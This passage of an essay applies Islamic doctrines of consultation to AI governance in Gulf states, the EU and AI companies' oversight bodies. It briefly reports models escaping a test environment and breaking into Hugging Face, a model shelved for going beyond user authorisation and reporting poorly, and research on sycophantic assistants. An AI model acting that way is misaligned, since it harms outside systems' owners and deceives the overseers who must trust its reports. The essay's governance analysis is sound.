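| Qatar | The council, about laws and the budget | Two thirds can override him, but he can suspend the law | The emir | Two thirds of the council, with the emir |
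| Bahrain | Both chambers, about laws | Two thirds can override him | Voters choose one chamber and the king the other; he can dissolve the elected one | Two thirds of each chamber, with the king |
| Kuwait before May 2024 | The assembly, about laws | Two thirds could override him | Voters; the emir could dissolve it but had to hold elections within two months | Two thirds of the assembly, with the emir |
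| Kuwait since May 2024 | Nobody outside the government | He decides | There are no members | The emir, in practice |

Kuwait's old rules were the best in the table, but they did not keep the assembly open. An article that forbids a ruler to close parliament works only if officials and soldiers refuse to help him do it, as Tunisians and Ottomans learned in the nineteenth century.

### Who made the main decisions on AI

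Gulf rulers and their cabinets have made nearly all the large decisions on AI. In Saudi Arabia, a royal order created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) in 2019. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, which he chairs. That same week Abu Dhabi and the United States announced a data-centre campus planned to use five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

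No assembly seems to have voted on either project, and the law probably did not require a vote. The Saudi council must review laws, treaties and concessions, and a company that a sovereign fund sets up with its own money is normally none of these. The state must therefore consult the council on a minor amendment to the traffic code but not on a decision to spend billions on computing power. Al-Qurtubi's test, whether a matter's benefit or harm reaches everyone, would probably require consultation on the spending but not on the amendment, although applying it here is an inference.

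The United Arab Emirates has a Federal National Council of forty members, half of them elected by a limited electorate. It can discuss bills and recommend changes, but the rulers of the seven emirates can enact a law over its objections. The Library of Congress (2024) describes a 2018 federal decree-law that lets the cabinet license AI projects where no legislation covers them and temporarily exempt them from any federal law. Under the UAE constitution, the government only has to notify the council of a decree-law. The cabinet can therefore temporarily exempt AI projects from laws the council has debated, under a power the council had no vote on.

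Abu Dhabi passed a law in 2024 creating a council to regulate AI projects, investments and research in the emirate. The emirate's ruler chooses the members, and *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (Middle East AI News) reports that he later enlarged it to eleven. One of the two new members had headed the federal accountability authority. This appointment may improve the advice the ruler receives without giving anyone else a say. At the federal level, *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that the prime minister approved a new authority for AI and data that answers directly to the cabinet.

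Saudi Arabia consulted experts more widely on its National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, which SDAIA published in April 2026. According to a law firm's account on the website Mondaq, SDAIA's mandate comes from a cabinet resolution. The same account reports that SDAIA prepared the framework by reviewing how Saudi organisations use AI and which rules already applied, comparing foreign frameworks, holding consultations and workshops with specialists and relevant bodies, and studying what future users would need.

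The framework applies to every public and private organisation in the kingdom. It measures risk by the likelihood and severity of harm and the uncertainty about how a model will behave in use. An organisation first describes its system, including where a person must check the output, and then sorts the risks into seven categories, such as bias, privacy and misinformation. It repeats the five-phase process as the system changes. The framework contains no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models, so it gives an official little basis for stopping a release if the company has documented its decision properly.

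Such workshops fit the old Maliki rule that a ruler should ask different advisers about different subjects. They also fit what al-Shawi called *istishara*, because SDAIA asked for advice but kept the power to decide. But patients might well want to be asked how many leaked records are worth a shorter hospital waiting list, which is not a technical question. Mondaq lists justice, transparency and human dignity among the Islamic values behind the framework, but not consultation.

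The Saudi cabinet approved the statute of an AI ethics centre in Riyadh in August 2026, in a session chaired by the crown prince, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026).

Qatar's Shura Council has debated AI but has not yet decided anything. The Qatar Shura Council (2026) reported that, at a sitting on 27 April 2026, members worried that technology was moving faster than legislators could examine it. They also raised bias, legal liability, changes in the labour market and dependence on foreign technology. *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation*, from Middle East AI News, reports that members sent a motion to draft an AI law to the committee on health, general services and the environment, which was to report back. The debate shows that appointed members can ask sensible questions,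 but not whether they would press them against the emir's wishes.

Kuwait has no assembly to consult, so any AI law it makes during the suspension will be a decree.

### Bahrain's AI bill

Bahrain is the only country where an assembly has tried to write an AI law itself, and the attempt began in the appointed chamber, the Shura Council. Five members, led by Ali Al Shehabi, proposed 38 articles, which the council approved on 28 April 2024. The Gulf Daily News reported a unanimous vote, while The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* recorded one dissenter, Bassam Albinmohamed. The government then had six months to turn the proposal into a bill and send it to parliament.

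Reports of the penalties vary a good deal. The Gulf Daily News reported at least three years in jail or a fine of up to 2,000 dinars, about $5,300. That would be a strange range, and the newspaper may have mistaken a maximum sentence for a minimum. Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2024) reports the same fine for people who program or introduce AI in ways that violate personal freedom, invade private life or undermine social traditions, the last category being vague enough to cover many chatbots.

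In *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*, Darwish summarises a letter the government sent to parliament objecting to the bill. The government mainly argued that existing laws on data protection, cybercrime, electronic transactions and civil liability already covered much of the bill. It also criticised the drafting. The word "processor" might mean a person or a machine, and the bill would apply only to organisations based in Bahrain, so a foreign company could serve Bahrainis without obeying it. The government preferred a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems under supervision before officials write detailed rules.

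The objection about foreign companies is strong, because most of the powerful models that Bahrainis use come from abroad. But it is a reason to widen the bill rather than drop it. The sandbox would let officials learn from experience. It would also leave the executive to decide what to permit, at least until someone wrote the rules.

The bill later came before the elected chamber's legal committee. By then, according to The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI*, it proposed up to ten years in prison. Developers and users of tools that spread falsehoods, tampered with data or helped online crime could face up to five years.

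In July 2026 Dalal Al Zayed, who chairs the Shura Council's legal committee and was one of the five sponsors of the 2024 proposal, told the newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) about an AI bill with a chapter on sanctions. These range from a warning to fines that rise with the gravity of the offence, withdrawal of a company's licence, and criminal penalties. The bill may be a heavily rewritten version of the 2024 proposal or a new one. Losing a licence matters more to a large developer than a fine of 2,000 dinars, so the later version would probably be much harder to ignore.

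Al-Watan (2026) reports that the king opened a new parliamentary session on 11 October 2026, the fifth of a term that normally has four. Parliament does not seem to have held a final vote on the AI bill by December.

The same parliament can move quickly on technology when the government wants it to. The elected chamber approved a government bill on digital identity services on 4 November and the Shura Council passed it on 29 November, according to Biometric Update's *Bahrain parliament backs private role in delivering digital ID services*. But the Gulf Daily News reports that the elected chamber's legal committee held up what appears to be the same package until experts could explain its technical terms. The Yemeni judge al-Mahdi recommends a similar process, in which the legislature hears specialists and then votes.

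In February 2026 the Shura Council also sent back a proposal from its own members for further study. Some of the AI bill's sponsors wanted a separate offence for making fake audio or video that defames people. The committee's reason was that existing criminal law was enough, according to the Daily Tribune's *Deepfake Offence Proposal Returned for Further Study*. The government made the same argument against the larger bill.

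The elected chamber has so far been keener to promote AI than to restrain it. It approved a proposal urging ministries to use more AI, according to The Daily Tribune's *Parliament backs wider use of AI and digitisation of routine government services*. Its sponsors included Abdulnabi Salman, the deputy speaker whom his colleagues later expelled.

The AI bill is the best-documented Gulf case of an assembly and a government disagreeing about AI. No jurist seems to have discussed it, so what follows is an inference from the two doctrines.

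Under advisory consultation, the government had to hear the Shura Council and consider the council's reasons. It went further by replying in writing with reasons of its own. Ibn Taymiyya required a ruler only to ask his advisers for their reasons, not to give his own. After sending that letter, the government could have abandoned the bill without failing in its duty. An advisory theorist's main complaint would be that ministers never consulted the council on some decisions, such as which AI systems the state buys.

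If consultation is binding, a letter of objections counts as a contribution to the debate, and ministers must accept the result. But defenders of that view would first have to say whose vote counts. Rida denied that deputies who owed their seats to government pressure represented the community, and he would hardly have accepted members appointed by the king. On his view, the vote of April 2024 bound nobody. The government's duty was to put a complete bill before the elected chamber in good time, argue against it there if it wished, and carry out whatever the members decided. A delay of more than two years is then a serious fault, because a government could avoid defeat by postponing the vote indefinitely.

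Al-Raysuni prefers elected advisers but accepts appointed ones, so he might give the Shura Council's near-unanimous vote more weight. He would still have to account for Bahrain's constitution, which requires the consent of both chambers. If the Council's vote alone bound the government, it would have to ignore the only members the public chose.

### An AI system in the cabinet

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies in January 2026. The Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, lists the system's tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies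 more efficient. The prime minister said he had consulted the president and obtained his approval. He did not mention a vote in any assembly or give the system a vote in the cabinet.

The system appears to be in use. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it, in the present tense, as a member of these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment to January 2026. The newsletter also reports a target of using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to run half of government sectors and operations within two years. There seems to be no independent account of what the system has advised or whether ministers have ever rejected its advice.

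Jurists expected an adviser to have good character, as al-Qurtubi's description shows. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet said that the person whom others consult holds a trust. An adviser who knowingly gives bad counsel betrays that trust and will answer to God for it. A ruler can also dismiss him, and his reputation suffers. These consequences do not deter software, which holds no post and, as far as anyone knows, has no soul to be judged.

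Al-Shafi'i's account of why judges consult supports the opposite view, because under it a judge should weigh an adviser's reasons and disregard his standing. A government can therefore consult AI on points it can check, as it consults a statistical yearbook. If an AI system flags a contradiction between two clauses of a bill, a minister can check the clauses himself, so it hardly matters that nobody can punish the system for being wrong.

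However, several commentators took the consultation in 3:159 partly as a way to honour the people consulted, and a government doesn't consult a yearbook in that sense. Verse 42:38 fits an AI adviser even less well, because it describes people deciding their own affairs, and a tax or a flood wall is not the AI's affair. Under the advisory view, a ruler can use the AI but still has to consult people. Under the binding view, the AI must never count towards a majority, because its vote could defeat someone who has to live with the result.

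Giving one system a seat on every board also weakens the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The boards may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A cabinet that asked its ministries for second opinions might hear its own adviser's view from several of them.

Flattery is another risk. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reports tests in which five AI assistants tended to tell users what they already believed. Al-Raysuni blamed advisers who say "You know best!" for turning ordinary rulers into autocrats, and a ruler could consult an AI system with the same habit at any hour. Newer models may flatter less, but ministers would need to test the one they use.

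Other Gulf officials describe their systems more modestly. The Qatari cabinet's secretariat launched a "Smart Legislative Advisor" that checks the language of draft laws and compares them with other countries' laws. A second Mondaq article calls it a supportive tool, despite its name. According to The Daily Tribune's *AI Strengthens Legislative Efficiency, Bahrain Tells IPU*, Al Zayed told parliamentarians from other countries that AI supports legislators' work while ethical and legislative responsibility stays with humans.

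Her position seems right, but it works only if a named person answers for the system's advice. If a cabinet follows bad advice from the system, the minister can blame the software, the engineers can blame the data, and the company that supplied the model can point to its terms of use. A government could avoid this by having an official sign each recommendation before it reaches the cabinet. That official would then be the adviser and would bear the trust described in the Prophet's saying.

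### The European Union's power to restrict models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, where necessary, ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the developer can challenge the fine in court.

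The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, both had to approve the EU's AI Act in 2024. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release. No Gulf assembly has yet had a comparable role in making an AI law.

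For decisions about a particular model, however, consultation in the EU is advisory. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert that a model may be dangerous, and the Commission decides whether to act. The Parliament does not vote on individual models. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but never has. Nobody designed the EU system with shura in mind, so the comparison is an inference, but it shows that a state can bind its executive on general rules while letting it overrule its advisers on individual cases.

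European law has also influenced AI legislation in other countries, including Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments. Al Zayed told the Gulf Daily News that Bahrain's law would draw on the European framework and on a model law for Arab states. The bill she described would let officials withdraw an AI company's licence, and the elected chamber can still decide whether to require them to consult anyone first.

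## Who can overrule an AI company's leaders

In most AI companies the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and regulators such as the European Commission usually act only after the release. It is unclear whether the duty to consult applies to a chief executive, because jurists wrote about rulers, judges and army commanders.

### Whether the duty covers companies

Al-Raysuni extends the duty to consult further than most writers. He asks whether advice is binding on a "ruler, leader, director or anyone else in authority", and he also wants people to consult one another in markets, trades and factories. IslamOnline applies the Qur'an's command to "all those who exercise authority among Muslims".

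Al-Raysuni's principle that a shared matter needs a shared decision could cover AI companies, because their decisions affect people who have never dealt with them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

The mosque is al-Raysuni's fullest example outside politics. He thinks regular worshippers should choose their imam and decide whether to remove him, which would let a majority of the people who use an institution overrule its leader. He cites hadith in which the Prophet condemns a man who leads a congregation that dislikes him. Two early scholars, Ahmad and Ishaq, said the dislike of one, two or three people did not matter, but the dislike of most of the congregation did.

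Unlike a mosque, a company has owners. Al-Raysuni lets individuals decide whether to consult about their private affairs, and a developer could argue that a model built with its investors' money is its own affair. Islamic law does restrict owners. The Prophet said that there should be no harm and no returning of harm, and jurists relied on this saying, for example, to stop a man from running a mill that shook his neighbour's walls. But the neighbour had to go to a judge, and the rule gave him no vote on whether to build the mill.

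The duty to consult is also Islamic, and most AI executives are not Muslim. Jurists disagreed about whether God holds non-Muslims responsible for the practical rules of Islamic law. Even for Humain, a Saudi AI company, the company's duties are hard to separate from those of the state that owns it.

Abd Ghadas, Abd Aziz and Ramli (2016) note in *Promoting Shariah Governance in Corporation* that few writers have examined consultation in business, and argue that companies, especially those in Islamic business, should practise shura. Mohiuddin and Islam (2016) go further in *Decision Making Style in Islam*, reading verse 42:38 as obliging managers to consult on important matters and accept the result unless it breaks Islamic law. A majority vote to serve alcohol at office parties would therefore be void. Their paper adds little to the case for binding consultation because it treats this reading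 of the verse as obvious, though jurists have disputed it for centuries.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy permits borrowing democratic mechanisms for private as well as public interests, so a company may let its staff or users vote, but it doesn't have to.

Al-Raysuni's principle seems strong enough to support a duty to consult when a company's decision could seriously harm outsiders, though applying it to AI is an inference. The case for making the result of the consultation binding is weaker, because a widely used model affects billions of people and no jurist has said how to count their votes.

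### What Islamic banks do

Some companies already obey outsiders on religious questions. *Centralisation of corporate governance framework for Islamic financial institutions* (Abd Razak, 2018) discusses a central board of scholars that acts as the highest authority on Islamic law for a country's Islamic banks. Malaysia has such a board, the Shariah Advisory Council of its central bank. The council's rulings bind Islamic banks and the courts, and in 2019 the country's highest court upheld this arrangement by five judges to four.

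Each Malaysian Islamic bank also has its own committee of scholars. *Shari'ah Corporate Governance Structure of Malaysian Islamic Banking and Finance* looks for traces of shura in the relationship between this committee and the bank's directors. The bank chooses and pays the scholars, but it needs the central bank's approval to appoint or dismiss them, which gives them some protection if they reject a profitable product.

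The Malaysian system resembles al-Juwayni's rule for untrained sultans, except that parliament has given the scholars' authority legal force. An AI regulator could copy this structure by letting outside specialists forbid the release of a model on defined grounds, such as help with biological weapons. The bank scholars would be unsuited to this role, because they rule on whether contracts are lawful and have no special knowledge of whether a model is dangerous.

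### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs releases of models that might cause severe harm through biology and chemistry, hacking, or faster AI research. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. Under its rules, a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and, if it has crossed a danger threshold, report on the safeguards.
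2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, studies the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group, and the group cannot "filibuster". The group's chair, rather than a majority of its members, makes any final decision the group needs to make.

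Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that rotating leadership and one-year terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The chair at the time had worked at OpenAI for five years. Short terms also let leaders replace an inconvenient adviser without dismissing them.

The jurist Ibn al-Azraq, whom al-Raysuni quotes, listed twelve conditions for an adviser, including that he should not fear that honest advice will harm him or someone dear to him. Employees whose jobs and shares depend on the company would struggle to meet this condition. Al-Raysuni finds the list excessive and reduces it to knowledge, integrity and experience. OpenAI's advisers probably have more knowledge and experience of its models than any outsider, so the company has good reason to consult them, though not to exclude outsiders.

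The framework also limits what the group considers. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most effects on jobs or schools therefore fall outside that definition, although al-Qurtubi's test would cover them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the EU, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. But it says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views.

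OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The company promises to tell the public why it released a major model, but it doesn't promise to publish the recommendation. Outsiders may therefore never learn if the leaders overrule their advisers. Publishing the recommendation would take little effort, and it would make it harder for leaders to consult only for show.

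OpenAI's directors have more power. Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. Quartz reported that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release.

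The committee's consultation is binding in one respect, since it can stop a release that the chief executive wants, but it cannot make him follow a majority of staff or users. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors.

An earlier board found such power hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Adam D'Angelo stayed and later joined the safety committee.

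The directors had the legal right to overrule Altman, but, like the Ottoman and Kuwaiti assemblies, they depended on people who sided with someone else. A safety committee that is thinking about a veto has to consider whether the engineers would stay after it.

OpenAI's rules also depend partly on its competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than its rival. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

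Outsiders have some power over such promises. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But developers write their own frameworks and can usually weaken them without penalty. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with the reasons, within thirty days.

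### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company.

Like those who loosen and bind, Anthropic's trust chooses the people in charge but doesn't govern. It can't directly order the company to withhold a model. If the chief executive ignored its concerns, it would have to work through the directors it had elected, who could disagree with it. As a safeguard for shareholders, a large enough majority of them can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

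Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. In the first version, in 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under later versions, the chief executive and a designated officer judged whether the safeguards were adequate and informed the board and the trust. The board could change the policy "in consultation with" the trust, which usually means that it could overrule the trustees after hearing their objections.

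In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. That argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it when it made the pledge, and the pledge mattered most in a close race.

Making consultation binding by agreement does not help much here, because Anthropic's leaders made their promise when they were already in charge, as 'Umar ibn 'Abd al-'Aziz did in Medina.

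The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has a more precise rule for commercial promises. In 1988 it held that a promise binds a person in conscience unless he has a valid excuse, and binds him in law if it was conditional and the other party spent money relying on it. The traditional example is a man who tells his neighbour, "Knock down your house and I will lend you the money to rebuild it." By analogy, an engineer who gave up a better-paid job because of the pause pledge might have a claim against Anthropic. But under the academy's rule, the person who made the promise must usually either keep it or compensate the person who relied on it. Compensating the engineer would not help people harmed by a model, and it is doubtful that the rule covers a general statement of policy.

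### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board has heard appeals about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on particular posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but need not adopt.

Meta's Oversight Board used both its binding and its advisory powers in a 2023 case from Cambodia. Prime Minister Hun Sen had posted a video in which he threatened to have his political opponents beaten. Meta left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

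The advice of Meta's Oversight Board still has some effect. In 2022 the board criticised the programme that gave celebrities and politicians extra review before Meta removed their posts, and made 32 recommendations. Meta said it would adopt 11 in full and 15 in part, consider one further, and reject five. But Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 without waiting for the board's advice, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

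Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, which protects members from dismissal over their rulings better than OpenAI protects its Safety Advisory Group. But the board's binding power covers only posts and accounts, so it cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model. Other shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg on a release either, because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

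The four questions to ask of any council bring out the differences:

| | What must leaders bring to it? | What if they disagree? | Who chooses the members? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Models that might cause severe harm, though leaders can decide without it | The chief executive decides | The company's leadership | The company's leadership, subject to the board |
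| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety tests for major releases | It can halt the release | The foundation's directors | The foundation's directors, within commitments to two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of some major decisions, and changes to the safety policy | The leaders decide, but the trust can replace directors it elected | The trustees | The trustees and the company, or a large majority of shareholders |
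| Meta's Oversight Board | Appeals about posts | Its ruling binds, but its policy advice does not | The board and its trustees, with Meta choosing the first members | Meta, the trustees and the board together |

None of these bodies gives the public a vote. OpenAI's committee is the only one with an explicit power to stop a release.

### Asking the public

Anthropic tried a much wider consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. At the time the company trained its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. The two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on existing statements or write their own, and they cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127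 statements.

The researchers chose statements by their support across groups rather than by total votes. Their software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied together the share of each group that agreed with a statement. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. A statement supported by 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one has 76 per cent support overall but scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. A statement supported by 70 per cent of each group has less support overall but scores $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

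This method protects a minority better than an ordinary vote. It is closer to al-Zamakhshari's account of the Supporters, who acted only when they had agreed, than to majority rule. But it also favours uncontroversial statements, so a group with an unusual but justified fear could have trouble getting it onto the list.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. In March 2024 the company said it had added a disability rights principle from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It replaced that constitution in January 2026 with a much longer document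 written mainly by its own staff.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank different answers to the same requests and give reasons, then compared their choices with what the document required. OpenAI reported in August that people mostly agreed with its rules and that it had changed some passages where they did not. It held back on changes they favoured that would allow erotica for adults, which it said needed more work, and political messages tailored to particular readers, which it thought risky.

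OpenAI may well have been right to be cautious about political messages, since a thousand people can all underestimate how effective such messages would be. Its caution also shows that the consultation was advisory, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. In 644 'Abd al-Rahman asked people in Medina about the decision he was about to make. Participants in the two companies' exercises could say how a model should behave, but neither company asked them whether to release one.

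The public cannot judge test results that a company keeps secret, but the company could ask people before the tests how much risk they would accept and for what benefit. It could then publish how its decision compared with their answers.

### Pledges, an accord and a shelved model

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry needed to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models. CBS News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

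An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than one who tests a finished product, but may still have no power to stop a release. Nobody outside the two companies could make them accept evaluators, and a public pledge doesn't by itself give an evaluator a veto. A written contract could give evaluators the right to publish their findings and protect them from dismissal. Ibn al-Azraq wanted advisers who could keep secrets, which suits a ruler planning a war, but an evaluator who must keep every secret cannot warn the people a model might harm.

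On 29 September the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The accord, which the Associated Press describes as a voluntary agreement on self-policing, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", which is close to how the Fiqh Academy describes a promise that nobody has spent money relying on. A government can pressure companies that want its contracts, so the executives may not have felt entirely free to refuse. But no court can enforce the accord, and each company decides how to respond to its auditor unless a law or contract gives the auditor more power.

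The day before the executives signed, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting to them on its work. Jain also said that OpenAI wants a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but that a persistent model may go beyond its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up.

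That trade-off depends partly on values. Customers gain most from a model that keeps trying, while the owners of other computer systems bear much of the risk if it tries too hard. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led to the break-in, and its interests differed from those of a customer who wanted a job finished.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. By contrast, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the companies themselves to manage any safety risks, CBS News reports.

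No public evidence shows that anyone outside OpenAI's leadership forced it to shelve the model. If the leaders had wanted to release it, the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped them. After a release, the European Commission could have restricted the model in the EU, and California could have sought penalties if OpenAI had broken its own published rules. No American regulator had a general power to require approval before a release.

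The leaders who made this decision can decide later that the model is ready, and of the people they consult, only the directors have to agree. Sacks could still say that the decision supports his view, since the company found a problem and acted on it.

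## One AI release decided under each view

A chief executive who wanted to follow shura would find almost nothing written about when to release a model. Muslim jurists who discuss AI have mostly asked whether a machine can issue fatwas. Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* examines how they discussed that question at a conference of Egypt's fatwa authority and at a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. Writers on AI ethics discuss who should oversee AI, which is closer to the subject, but they seldom mention consultation by name.

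### Islamic writing on who should oversee AI

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in the United States, is one of the most detailed proposals. It never mentions shura, but it proposes that Muslim organisations using AI in religious settings set up committees of scholars and technical experts to evaluate tools before use and "review and approve" later changes. A committee that must approve a change can presumably refuse it, so this is close to binding consultation, but it covers a mosque's chatbot and not the company that trained the model. For the wider industry, the paper proposes a consortium of scholars, technologists and lawyers that would set standards, audit systems and lobby governments, but would have no power to stop a release.

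AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite the Prophet's saying that everyone is a shepherd responsible for his flock, and they apply it to developers and executives. This supports the idea that an executive has duties like a ruler's. But defenders of advisory consultation use the same saying to argue that the decision should stay with the ruler.

Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, want independent oversight bodies of Islamic scholars, ethicists and AI specialists. Their example is a hospital in a mostly Muslim country where nobody could tell how an AI system had reached its diagnoses, or who was responsible when one was wrong. They don't mention shura or say whether the hospital would have to obey the oversight body. They also don't say who would appoint and pay its members, which matters at least as much.

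AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Ezieddin Elmahjub in Philosophy & Technology. They credit such work with showing how Muslims can keep their own beliefs about truth while using legal tools, such as analogy, to decide when to rely on AI's probable answers. These tools help someone judge a use of AI, but they don't establish who should make that decision.

Twelve Muslim women in Britain asked for shura in design workshops reported in a Northumbria University study. *Co-Designing Islamic AI Ethics*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the study, presents their request as a chart. Someone identifies a decision, consults a range of people including religious leaders, and gathers and balances their views, before the last step, "Human Decision-Makers Finalize".

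That reads like advisory consultation, since the people who finalise the decision need not be the people consulted. But the participants also worried about AI replacing human judgment, so the word "human" may only be meant to keep software from deciding. The summary also praises the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II for delaying the printing of the Qur'an because it would put people out of work. Historians have questioned whether he gave such an order, and the summary describes him weighing the matter himself and doesn't mention anyone he consulted.

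### An invented case

The following case is invented, and how each theory applies to it is an inference. The case assumes that the duty to consult covers companies and that the chief executive is a Muslim who accepts the duty but has no training in Islamic law.

A company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Under its published limit, the company will not release a model that can complete more than 20 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks without help. Its testers gave the model 200 such tasks, and it completed 36, or 18 per cent. The chief executive wants to release the model.

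The company's charter, which he accepted when he took the job, requires him to consult nine advisers before he releases any model this close to the limit. The board of directors appoints the advisers for fixed terms. If at least two thirds of them oppose the release, he must wait ninety days and may then decide for himself. Six of the nine want to delay.

His decision contains a legal question, an expert question and a choice of action. The legal question is whether Islamic law forbids the release. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that nobody may weigh benefits against harms where an act is clearly prohibited, so he would not consult the advisers about a program built only to empty bank accounts. No explicit text deals with a general tool that criminals might misuse, and all nine advisers agree that releasing one is not forbidden in itself.

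A mufti might still tell the executive that this release is unlawful because it exposes people to foreseeable harm. Fazal explains that a fatwa is not binding, so the person who receives it may accept or reject it. A jurist's opinion that an explicit text applies therefore does not end the discussion, as the text itself would. The mufti would also have to wait for the testers to finish, because he needs them to tell him how dangerous the model is.

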